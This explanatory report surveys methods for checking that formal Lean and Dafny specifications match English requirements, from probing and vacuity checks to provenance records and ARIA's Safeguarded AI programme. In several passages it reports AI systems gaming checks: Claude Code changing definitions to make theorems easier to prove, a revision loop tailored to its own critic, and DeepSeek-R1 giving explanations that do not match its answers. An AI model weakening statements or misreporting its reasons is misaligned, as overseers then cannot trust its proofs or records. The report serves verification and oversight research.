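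Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating 460 pairs of texts with 4,982 links. Of the eight AI models that Feng and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects. It judged whether a translation had any defect with an average accuracy of 93.1 percent over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found *every* defect in only 34.3 percent of the defective items, and in only 4.5 percent of those with two or more. A team that fixes only what the model reports will therefore often leave some defects in place. Repeating the review gives limited help, since on average the models missed nearly two thirds of the defects in all three attempts.

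In a second test, the models could answer "undecidable". Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text and the stated assumptions from 146 items, which left 85 with several reasonable readings and no way to choose between them. Astra recognised only 28.2 percent of these as undecidable. For the rest, it filled in its own assumption and gave a definite verdict. When Feng and colleagues restored the context, once for a reading that made the translation faithful and once for one that made it unfaithful, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9 percent of cases. It could therefore interpret each reading but usually failed to notice that the text allowed both. This is a problem for any tool that relies on a model to detect when clarification is needed.

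The meaning of a statement may also depend on definitions deep within a project. One project in OpenAI's October release ends in a theorem whose entire statement is `main : MainStatement`. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that starts from such a theorem and collects the definitions that determine its meaning. The program leaves out proofs and does not follow definitions into Lean's own library or Mathlib. A language model then compares the collection with the English claim.

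The program kept 24 of the 4,550 declarations in the code that this theorem imports. These declarations show that the Lean theorem guarantees a geometric object without specifying its dimension, whereas the paper guarantees a two-dimensional one. OpenAI discloses this omission in its notes on the project. Astra nevertheless reported that the theorem matched the paper when it could search the whole project.

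Shen and colleagues used the method on 201 theorems from 173 OpenAI projects, but no human has checked the verdicts yet, so their accuracy is unknown. The program's clearer benefit is that it reduces how much a human has to read. Half of the theorems depend on 17 or fewer declarations from their own project, though one depends on 1,041. Because the program stops at the library, it leaves out conventions defined there, such as truncated subtraction. A reviewer would see that a requirement subtracts natural numbers, but not what Lean does when the result would be negative.

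### Asking about a case on which two readings differ

Probing lets a person choose between two candidate formulas without reading them. A solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false, and the person says which result they intended. For example, the integer and natural-number versions of `budget - spent ≥ 0` differ whenever spending exceeds the budget, so one could ask a finance officer who doesn't know Lean, "The budget is 100 and the agent has spent 250. Has it met the requirement?"

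*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a tool called ARTEMIS. Engineers accept or reject short traces, which are records of how a system might behave over time, and each answer eliminates some candidate translations. On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, ARTEMIS produced 1.57 times as many correct translations as earlier tools, with up to 10.83 times less manual effort. But as with Acar and Goldweber's entailment graph, users get no question about a mistake that all the candidates share.

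*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, June 2026) tests a formal translation without needing other candidates or a person to answer questions. A language model reads the English statement and predicts which other statements, called probes, should follow from it and which should not. Lean then tries to derive each probe from the formal translation, and a result that contradicts the prediction counts as evidence of a mistranslation. To find probes that detect particular errors, a program damages the original in a known way, for instance by swapping two quantifiers, and the model looks for consequences that distinguish the original from the damaged copy.

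The paper's benchmark is reported to have 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, although the categories in its table add up to 2,132. Fixed rules generated most of the errors in these pairs. At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, probing detected 89.6 percent of the mistranslations, compared with 63.3 percent for a language model acting as judge and 58.9 percent for translation back into English. Probing caught 94 percent of quantifier errors and 93 percent of missing hypotheses, but only 66 percent of type-conversion errors, which are the closest to the budget mistake. On 384 translations by an AI system, probing's verdicts agreed with experts' almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

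Those results deserve more weight than the theory behind them. Mohammad and Sheikh call a translation faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to nearly all the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. Their own example shows what is wrong with this. The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function f on a compact set K has a maximum:

```
intended:  there is an x in K such that, for every y in K,   f(y) ≤ f(x)
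swapped:   for every y in K there is an x in K such that     f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

The swapped version is trivial, since x can be y itself. But both versions are theorems, and any two theorems are provably equivalent, because proving A and B separately proves "A if and only if B". The trivial version is therefore faithful by the paper's definition.

In practice, the method can still tell the two apart because Lean gets only 30 seconds per probe and often cannot prove a hard probe without using the translation. With a perfect prover, every true probe would follow from either version. This undermines the main detection theorem, which assumes that the prover never fails on the probes and that each probe exposes a given error with probability at least α. These assumptions cannot both hold for the swapped theorem.

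When those assumptions do hold, the chance that k independent probes all miss the error is at most (1 − α)ᵏ. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at 0.31 for type conversions. If they divided their 32 probes evenly among four kinds of error, eight would target type conversions and should catch about 95 percent of them. The measured rate was only 66 percent, which suggests that some of these errors are missed by nearly every probe. If so, adding more probes won't help much.

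The definition works better for requirements than for theorems. A requirement such as `spent ≤ budget` is true in some situations and false in others, so another formula is equivalent to it only if the two have the same truth value in every situation.

The paper also describes a blind spot called "convention drift", a difference in convention that no probe can detect. In its example, the English statement is that a group homomorphism (a map that respects multiplication) is injective if only the identity maps to the identity. The Lean version uses monoids, in which elements need not have inverses. The method accepted this version as a faithful translation, but the statement is false for monoids. Adding two natural numbers, for instance, maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same number, even though only (0, 0) maps to 0.

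### Translating back into English

People who cannot read a formula can read an English description of it, but a writer who already knows what the formula should mean may describe the intended meaning instead of the actual one. To avoid this, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, gave one model the formal text without the requirement and asked it to describe what the text guarantees. A second model then compared the description with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The first model described the result as containing everything except the *last* element, which exposed a wrong index.

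Amster and colleagues tested the two-step method on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. A third of the pairs were harmless rewrites, so a judge could not score well just by noticing edits. The score was the average of the share of faithful texts accepted and the share of flawed texts rejected. The two-step method scored between 87.9 and 93.1 percent, 4.2 to 6.0 points better than a single judge that saw both texts and had the same hints. Letting the describing model see the requirement lowered the share of flawed texts rejected by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

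Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean statements, the two-step method rejected 88.4 percent of the flawed texts, while the single judge with the hints rejected 95.9 percent. For a safety requirement, where a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm, the single judge might be the better choice. The two-step method's advantage also depended on which model was the judge. In a variant where the judge was also given the formal text, Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well in a single call as with the two-step method.

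*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces the final judgment with a solver check. A model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English again. The solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. For 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, they were equivalent 45 to 67 percent of the time before repair, depending on the model and the area of law. After repair, rules that still failed the check were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely as the others to have drifted from the original wording, according to a separate language-comparison model.

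The two formulas can match even when the translation is wrong. If the model leaves out an exception the first time, the English description won't mention it, and the second formula will leave it out too.

### Translating the same text twice

Two translators who both work from the original text can avoid that problem. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tried this with the eligibility criteria of 96 clinical trials. One copy of GPT-4.1-mini wrote a formal rule, another wrote a program from the same text without seeing the rule's thresholds, and the Dafny verifier checked whether the program obeyed the rule. The rule and the program agreed on 59.3 percent of the 91 usable documents and directly contradicted each other on 26.4 percent.

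One copy of the model was told to follow the wording literally, and the other to infer thresholds that the text implied, so the result doesn't quite show that a model disagrees with itself 40 percent of the time. But both instructions are reasonable, and each disagreement points to a sentence that somebody should look at. A pair of newer models agreed on only 34.4 percent.

Agreement between the translators is informative only if they work independently. In an earlier version of the experiment, both received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and verification succeeded for 50 of 52 documents. Maji points out that the translators had no chance to disagree, because the list had already settled the difficult choices. In a later run with a weaker model, one program agreed with the rule it was supposed to match only because it called that rule.

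### Vacuity checks and deliberately broken systems

The next two checks don't need a second translation or an English description. A vacuity check asks whether the formula excludes anything at all. For the budget formula over natural numbers, Lean can settle this in one line:

```
example (budget spent : ℕ) : budget - spent ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof uses no facts about the agent, so the requirement is vacuous. A requirement of the form "if A, then B" is also vacuous if A can never happen, as with the pressure sensor that could never report more than 255, so one should also check that A is possible.

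Vacuity checks find only formulas that no system could violate. The failure-rate formula `1000 * failures / hours ≤ 1` passes because a system with five failures in 1,000 hours would violate it, but it still accepts an untested system.

Engineers can reveal such partial weaknesses by deliberately introducing a fault into a system and checking whether the specification excludes the faulty version, called a mutant. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) automated this for Dafny with 40 kinds of fault and tried it on 794 real programs. They inspected some undetected mutants by hand and found five specifications that were too weak.

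A mutant can survive even a strong specification, because some edits don't change what the program does. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of verified software repairs, the verifiers rejected all but 294 of 25,457 mutants, and some survivors may reflect a failed proof search. Random faults are also fairly easy to exclude, so *SWE-Proof* adds wrong programs designed to satisfy the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one.

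Neither kind of fault reveals a specification that is too strict. A formula that no system can satisfy rejects every mutant, so an engineer must also check that a correct system passes.

### The budget requirement under each method

The table shows the methods applied by hand to `budget - spent ≥ 0` over natural numbers, a formal version of the requirement that the remaining budget is never negative.

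| Method | Does it catch the error? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Structured sentence, as in FRET | No | No field asks how subtraction works |
| Phrase alignment | Perhaps | The reviewer has to notice that no source phrase supports the choice of natural numbers |
| Review of definitions, as in MechAlign | Perhaps | It shows the number type but stops before the library's definition of subtraction |
| Probing | Yes, if someone asks about overspending | The formula accepts spending of 250 from a budget of 100 |
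| Translation back into English | Perhaps | "Budget minus spending is at least zero" sounds right; the description has to mention that subtraction stops at zero |
| Independent formalizations | Only if the translators choose different number types | Two translators who both choose natural numbers will agree |
| Vacuity check | Yes | Lean proves the formula without any facts about the agent |
| Deliberately broken system | Yes | An agent that overspends still passes |

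The vacuity check takes the least effort of these methods and can be done without deciding what the requirement means, so it makes sense to run it first. It can't replace the others. For example, changing the limit from 0 to −20 gives a formula that is wrong over the integers but not vacuous. Testing the formula on an agent that overspends by 10 would reveal that error.

### When one model writes and judges

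Two checks that each miss 10 percent of errors together miss 1 percent if their mistakes are independent. If both checks use a model that misreads the same words in the same way, the second catches almost none of the errors that the first missed.

The strongest sign of this problem comes from a system that tried to improve its translations. In Hirtz and colleagues' system, a language model criticises each translation and the system revises it until the critic is satisfied. A different model judged the results afterwards:

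| Share that compiled and passed | System's own critic | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Revised using Lean's error messages only | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Revised using error messages and the critic | 93.7% | 77.3% |

The critic's feedback raised the system's own score by 19 points and the outside score by 2.3. Some of the gap may be because the outside judge was stricter, requiring a translation to pass four times out of four. But the two scores were almost equal before the system started using the critic's feedback to revise, so most of the apparent gain probably came from tailoring translations to the critic. The critic agreed with human annotators on 71.1 percent of 45 deliberately difficult drafts.

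Having one model translate and another diagnose errors can help. In one of Amrollahi and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.2 did both and attributed most failures to the first translation step. When Claude diagnosed the errors instead, the share of traffic rules with matching formulas after repair rose from 82.7 to 90.7 percent. However, matching formulas can still be unfaithful to the rule, and different models may learn the same misreadings from similar training data.

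Translators can also copy errors into the specification from the code it is meant to check. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for faulty programs, and some of those programs then passed verification. In one setting with GPT-5.4-mini, the faulty program had misled the model in 17 such cases, and the specification was merely too weak in 12. It is safer to have the specification written and approved before the translator sees any code.

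### What people can be asked, and what they notice

Only people can say what they intended, but their time is limited. A project with 300 requirements and ten questions about each would need 3,000 answers, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. People asked many trivial questions will probably start approving whatever the tool suggests.

Well-chosen questions shorten the list. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, four answers narrow sixteen candidates to one. A solver can also skip situations that cannot occur and take its examples from Acar and Goldweber's ambiguity residue where that is available. A choice that affects many requirements, such as the number type for money, needs only one question. AI reviewers alone won't keep the list short. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), they flagged most of the faulty Lean statements but also many sound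 ones, so people had to sort through the flags.

How well people review a formal text themselves is less clear. The ProofNet theorem about vector spaces shows that an error can survive expert curation. *AuXSpec* (2026) made a broader comparison by reviewing 300 reference problems against their English descriptions and also trying to prove the formal versions correct. It confirmed errors in 22 problems, 21 of them through human review. But among the 14 problems with errors in the specification itself, review and proving both found the error in only three. The two methods evidently catch different mistakes, and both may have missed others.

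These were natural errors, so nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant errors and count how many of them reviewers find. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports a very small test of this kind, in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification. All three noticed an ethical problem with surveillance, only the programmer noticed a security flaw, and nobody fully identified a logical contradiction. The test provides almost no evidence about people who review Lean, because it had only three participants and the specification was not written in a formal language.

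A proper experiment would not be hard to run, because the game that Liehr and colleagues use for training already pairs a sound Lean statement with a subtly flawed one. Researchers could mix flawed statements with unaltered ones, without telling participants how many are flawed, and record which errors they miss, how long they take, and whether an English description or a concrete example helps.

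## Recording who made each choice

When a finance officer confirms that an agent may not spend 250 from a budget of 100, somebody has to write the decision down. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, points out that such answers are left in a chat log or a review comment, or not recorded at all. People then have to answer the same question again for the next requirement, and may answer it differently. A provenance record would keep the decision with the specification, along with who or what made it, the source words it was based on, and the reasons for it.

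A part of a specification can come from the words of the requirement, a library convention, an AI system's decision or a named person's approval, and one line often combines several of these. In `budget - spent ≥ 0`, the `≥ 0` comes from the words "never negative", the number type from the translator, and the rule for subtraction from Lean's library. If the finance officer approved the line, the record should include their name and what they saw when they approved it, because someone who saw only the formula may not have known how Lean subtracts.

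Engineers call such links traceability, and current AI tools provide little of it. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements*, a 2026 survey, found no tool that turns freely worded requirements into tests fully automatically and also keeps formal links between the two. The tools that keep links restrict how requirements can be worded, and those that rely entirely on generative language models keep none. Developers want these links. In *What Should I Do?* (2026), a study of guidelines for using AI in software engineering, one participant wanted AI to "disclose its assumptions and flag uncertainty instead of sounding confident when it's guessing".

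Most evidence on provenance records comes from existing practice and programme plans. A few small trials tested related tools on ordinary software, but none tested complete records for formal safety requirements.

### What Lean and version control already record

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. According to Lean's reference manual, the list should contain only the standard axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other name indicates a missing proof, a calculation that Lean's kernel did not check, or an assumption that somebody added. If an engineer declares an axiom that a sensor never fails, the axiom's name will appear in the list for every theorem that relies on it. But if the engineer builds the same assumption into the definition of a sensor, the list will not show it.

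Lean can also display the types, conversions and instances that its elaborator inserted. The manual advises readers who doubt a statement to check its definitions, especially any custom notation and type classes. Some external checkers can print a statement without the notation defined in the file, which would expose a trick such as making `a + b + c` mean a + b − c.

Version control systems such as Git show who changed each line and when. If an AI agent works under an engineer's account, the history may show the engineer's name next to lines the engineer has never read. Giving the agent its own account fixes that, but the history still doesn't show which phrase of the informal requirement the agent was translating.

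None of these tools records the readings that somebody considered and rejected. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of why this matters. A team asks AI agents to "make long-running tools asynchronous without breaking existing assistants". One agent makes each call return a job number immediately. Another keeps the old waiting behaviour behind a method that only looks asynchronous, and a third expects the tool to call back when it has finished. Each change passes its own tests, but the parts no longer work together.

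Suppose a person then settles on job numbers, and later somebody asks the team to restore callbacks. The current specification describes only job numbers, so it doesn't show whether the team rejected callbacks as a way of signalling completion or never added them as optional notifications. Restoring them would reverse a decision in the first case and add a harmless feature in the second.

### People approve the statement and AI supplies the proof

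The simplest form of attribution is to divide the work between files. A person writes or approves the statement, an AI system writes the proof, and nobody has to ask who is responsible for which. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool that accepted Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, enforces this division:

1. A person writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI system supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof.
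2. Comparator builds the files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution cannot tamper with the rest of the computer.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition that the statement uses, is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms that the person has permitted.
5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, optionally, through a second kernel called nanoda.

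Comparing definitions matters because two theorems can look identical and mean different things. If the challenge defines `maxSpeed` as 30 and the solution defines it as 300, both files can contain the line `speed ≤ maxSpeed`, but Comparator would reject the solution because the definitions differ.

In December 2025, Rute urged other Lean users to try Comparator, though he called it at best a beta version (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). Lean's manual now describes it as the "gold standard" for proofs that might be malicious, a category in which the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Lean's own benchmark for AI systems similarly bars solvers from editing the file that contains the statement. Proofs may use three extra libraries, but statements may not import them, which limits how much a reader of the statement has to trust.

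Comparator takes the challenge file as given, so it shows that the AI system proved the approved statement, but not who approved it or whether they understood it. The person can also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, in which case the solver chooses part of the statement. In one example from Comparator's documentation, a challenge is meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by requiring the solver to supply a proposition equivalent to it. The challenge's author expects "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver fills in a definition.

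A safety specification could have the same gap. If the open definition is `maxDose` and the challenge requires only that it be greater than zero, 50 and 5,000 both pass. Since agents tend to fill placeholders unless told otherwise, a team should keep undecided values out of the part the agent is allowed to complete.

In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects, an applicant trained as a mathematician argues that humans should write the statements. The applicant wants to formalize theoretical work on AI safety, including research by John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. For each piece, the applicant would write a short article with only the definitions and claims, notes on any differences from the original, and a Lean file with the statements and some simple lemmas to test the definitions. AI systems would write most of the proofs, and Comparator would check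 that the proofs match the statements.

The applicant argues that if an AI system writes the statements, formal proof could offer much less protection against a system that tries to mislead people, because no robust tool can check whether a statement is faithful. The applicant has seen Claude Code occasionally change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove.

Statements written by humans can still be wrong, as the errors in CLEVER's reference specifications show. But a human author has no incentive to weaken a statement to help the prover, and can explain later what they meant. The proposal also acknowledges that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system, a problem that no division of work solves. Its argument is untested, since it is only a plan for one person with a budget of $7,000 to $30,000 and reports no results.

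### ARIA's plans for inspectable choices

The largest programme with similar aims is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under the original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), fine-tuned AI models would help people produce the world model, specification and proof that guaranteed safe AI requires. Specifications and world models would be kept under version control, and humans would audit every change.

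Dalrymple gave an example of such a specification. In words, it reads:

```
probability that someone is harmed under the AI controller
but would not have been harmed if it had done nothing       <   1 in 10,000
```

A provenance record for this short formula should show who decided what counts as harm and who counts as "someone", who accepted the figure of 1 in 10,000, and who chose doing nothing as the baseline, and why. This baseline can make the formula miss serious harm. Suppose the controller runs a ventilator and kills a patient with bad settings. The patient would also have died if the controller had done nothing, so the formula doesn't count the death.

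ARIA changed the programme as AI improved. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency cancelled its machine-learning track because he expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Under the second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million intended for fine-tuning goes to tools for modelling and verification instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on the original workflow less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

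Ammann is more explicit about specifications in the new thesis, arguing that as AI systems take over proof search, the main things people have to trust become the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme's goals therefore include tools that expose edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that make "the provenance of specific choices and changes inspectable". Another part of the programme includes a planned database that would keep abandoned branches of work as well as successful ones. The database could preserve rejected readings if an AI system wrote each one out as a formula, but a reading that the system dismissed before writing anything would leave no branch to keep.

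The two versions also differ on how much people should read. The 2024 workflow had humans review all changes. Ammann wants tools that direct people's attention to where it is most needed, so that a small team can supervise a much larger number of agents. This is more realistic given how much agents now write, but people also have to trust the tools' choice of what to show them.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and these are goals for tools that researchers are still building. In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026) writes that his company, HASH, leads the work on how people and AI systems interact. He lists existing products that could contribute, including a database that tracks provenance, but reports no trial results.

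### Trials of decision records in ordinary programming

Mitsui's study comes closest to testing a record of individual choices. Each of its "decision pins" contains an open question, an input on which two readings give different results, and the result that a person chose. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, the question might be what to do with a negative radius. With a radius of −2, one reading gives an error and the other gives −33.51. A radius of 3.5 would not work as the input because both readings give the same volume.

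To create a pin, an AI model lists the open questions in a requirement and writes two small programs that differ on one of them. Software then runs both to confirm that they give different outputs on the pin's input. Mitsui tried this on 40 programming tasks, each with one planted ambiguity, and got usable pins for 85 percent of the ambiguities with one model and 90 percent with another. Ordinary tests were much less reliable. Of 600 AI-generated test suites for the same tasks, 42.7 percent had no test that distinguished the two readings.

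One case shows why a record should include something a computer can run. A stored rule required a function to preserve the type of its input, so that 3.5 gave 29.75. Another rule required invalid input to produce an error. Given these two rules and ten others, both models rejected 3.5 as invalid. Mitsui then asked each model five times which existing rules conflicted with the type rule, and neither ever named the right one. Running the recorded input exposed the conflict immediately.

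The pins did not guide the models better than a prose rule that stated exactly when it applied. Their advantage is that the same record also serves as a test. The benchmark supplied the decisions, so the trial did not measure how long people would take to make them or whether they would choose well.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people did make the decisions. Aporia is a programming assistant that asks yes-or-no design questions and keeps the answers in an editable "Decision Bank", with tests for each. Fourteen programmers completed one task with Aporia and one with Claude Code, then described from memory how their program behaved. With Aporia, 4.7 percent of the behaviours they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1 percent with Claude Code. Aporia also asked far more questions, so the improvement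 may come from answering them and not from the record. Each task lasted 25 minutes, too short to show whether a record helps a colleague who reads it a year later.

Wang and colleagues asked ten experienced researchers and developers to judge proposed changes using either source fragments alone, a ledger with links between the fragments, or the same ledger with added information about dependencies. They judged 18 of 20 cases correctly with the fragments alone and all 20 with each version of the ledger. Both errors came from how one person interpreted a label. The cases were too easy to show whether the ledger helps.

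### A provenance record for the payment service

The record below is an illustration with a fictional approver. It covers one word of the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", in the version of Acar and Goldweber's example where the service handles card payments on an open network.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source phrase | "authenticated" |
| Readings considered | Mutual TLS and a signed payment token; mutual TLS and an approved address; mutual TLS alone; any valid credential |
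| Reading chosen | Mutual TLS and a signed payment token |
| Chooser | AI translator, with model version and date |
| Grounds | The card industry's standard requires proof of authorization for payments; no address list covers all legitimate clients |
| Check | A request with a valid certificate, from an approved address but without a token, must violate the formula |
| Approver | H. Brandt, head of payment security, 3 December 2026, after deciding the check case |

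The check is useful because the other three readings accept that request. If an engineer later weakens the formula to mutual TLS alone, running the check will reveal the change even if nobody opens the record. The grounds should cite the exact clause of the standard so that Brandt can look it up. The citation also lets the team search for every entry that depends on that clause when the standard changes.

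Other parts of the formula need their own entries, even when no word in the requirement supports them. Suppose the software library that validates tokens accepts them for up to a minute after they expire. The requirement doesn't mention expiry, so the entry has a blank source phrase and lists the library's default as the chooser. The approver should also stay blank until somebody decides that a minute is acceptable. Brandt could then find the unstated choices that still need review by searching for entries with no source phrase and no approver.

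### Stated reasons and unread records

An AI system may record a reason that had nothing to do with its choice. It might choose the token reading because the existing code already uses tokens, and then cite the card standard because that sounds better. Models sometimes give explanations that don't match their answers, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the formalization-gaming experiment.

This matters less than it seems for many choices, because Brandt can read the standard and decide the check case without knowing why the system made its choice. Mitsui's pins contain no reasons. The record should present an AI system's grounds as a claim for somebody to verify, and a choice supported only by the system's own explanation should go to a person.

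Checks can also mislead. In one of Mitsui's tasks, the input separated two programs only because one of them had an unrelated bug, and the pin then rejected ten correct programs. A missing reading is harder to deal with, because if the translator never lists the reading that the author intended, the record will be wrong even if every field is accurate. A second system that lists readings independently might supply the missing reading, unless it misses the same one.

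The other objection is that nobody will read a long record. Mitsui asked a model to review requirements for open questions. It found the planted ambiguity in all 30 reviews, but it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3 percent of the points concerned that ambiguity. People already skip much of what AI systems give them to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that many AI-written changes to software receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing of the rest.

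Approval can become a habit too. In the Aporia trial, one programmer trusted the process because the questions "kept lining up with things that I thought were appropriate". Such trust is reasonable when the questions are good, but it makes a bad question easier to miss. *Asking the Right Question* accepts that whoever approves a formal statement still has to understand it, along with its definitions and assumptions. A signature is not proof of that understanding, and asking Brandt to decide the check case before seeing the translator's answer would give better evidence, at least for that case.

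A record can still be useful if nobody reads it from start to finish. Software can run all the checks after every change, and investigators can look up the relevant entry after an accident. Wang and colleagues suggest a full review only for certain changes, such as those that affect permissions or an interface other teams use, and ordinary code review for other local edits. They also warn that a polished record with missing links can create false confidence. For safety requirements, people would have to set the rule for which choices need review, because an AI system that used its own judgment could leave out the ones that matter most.
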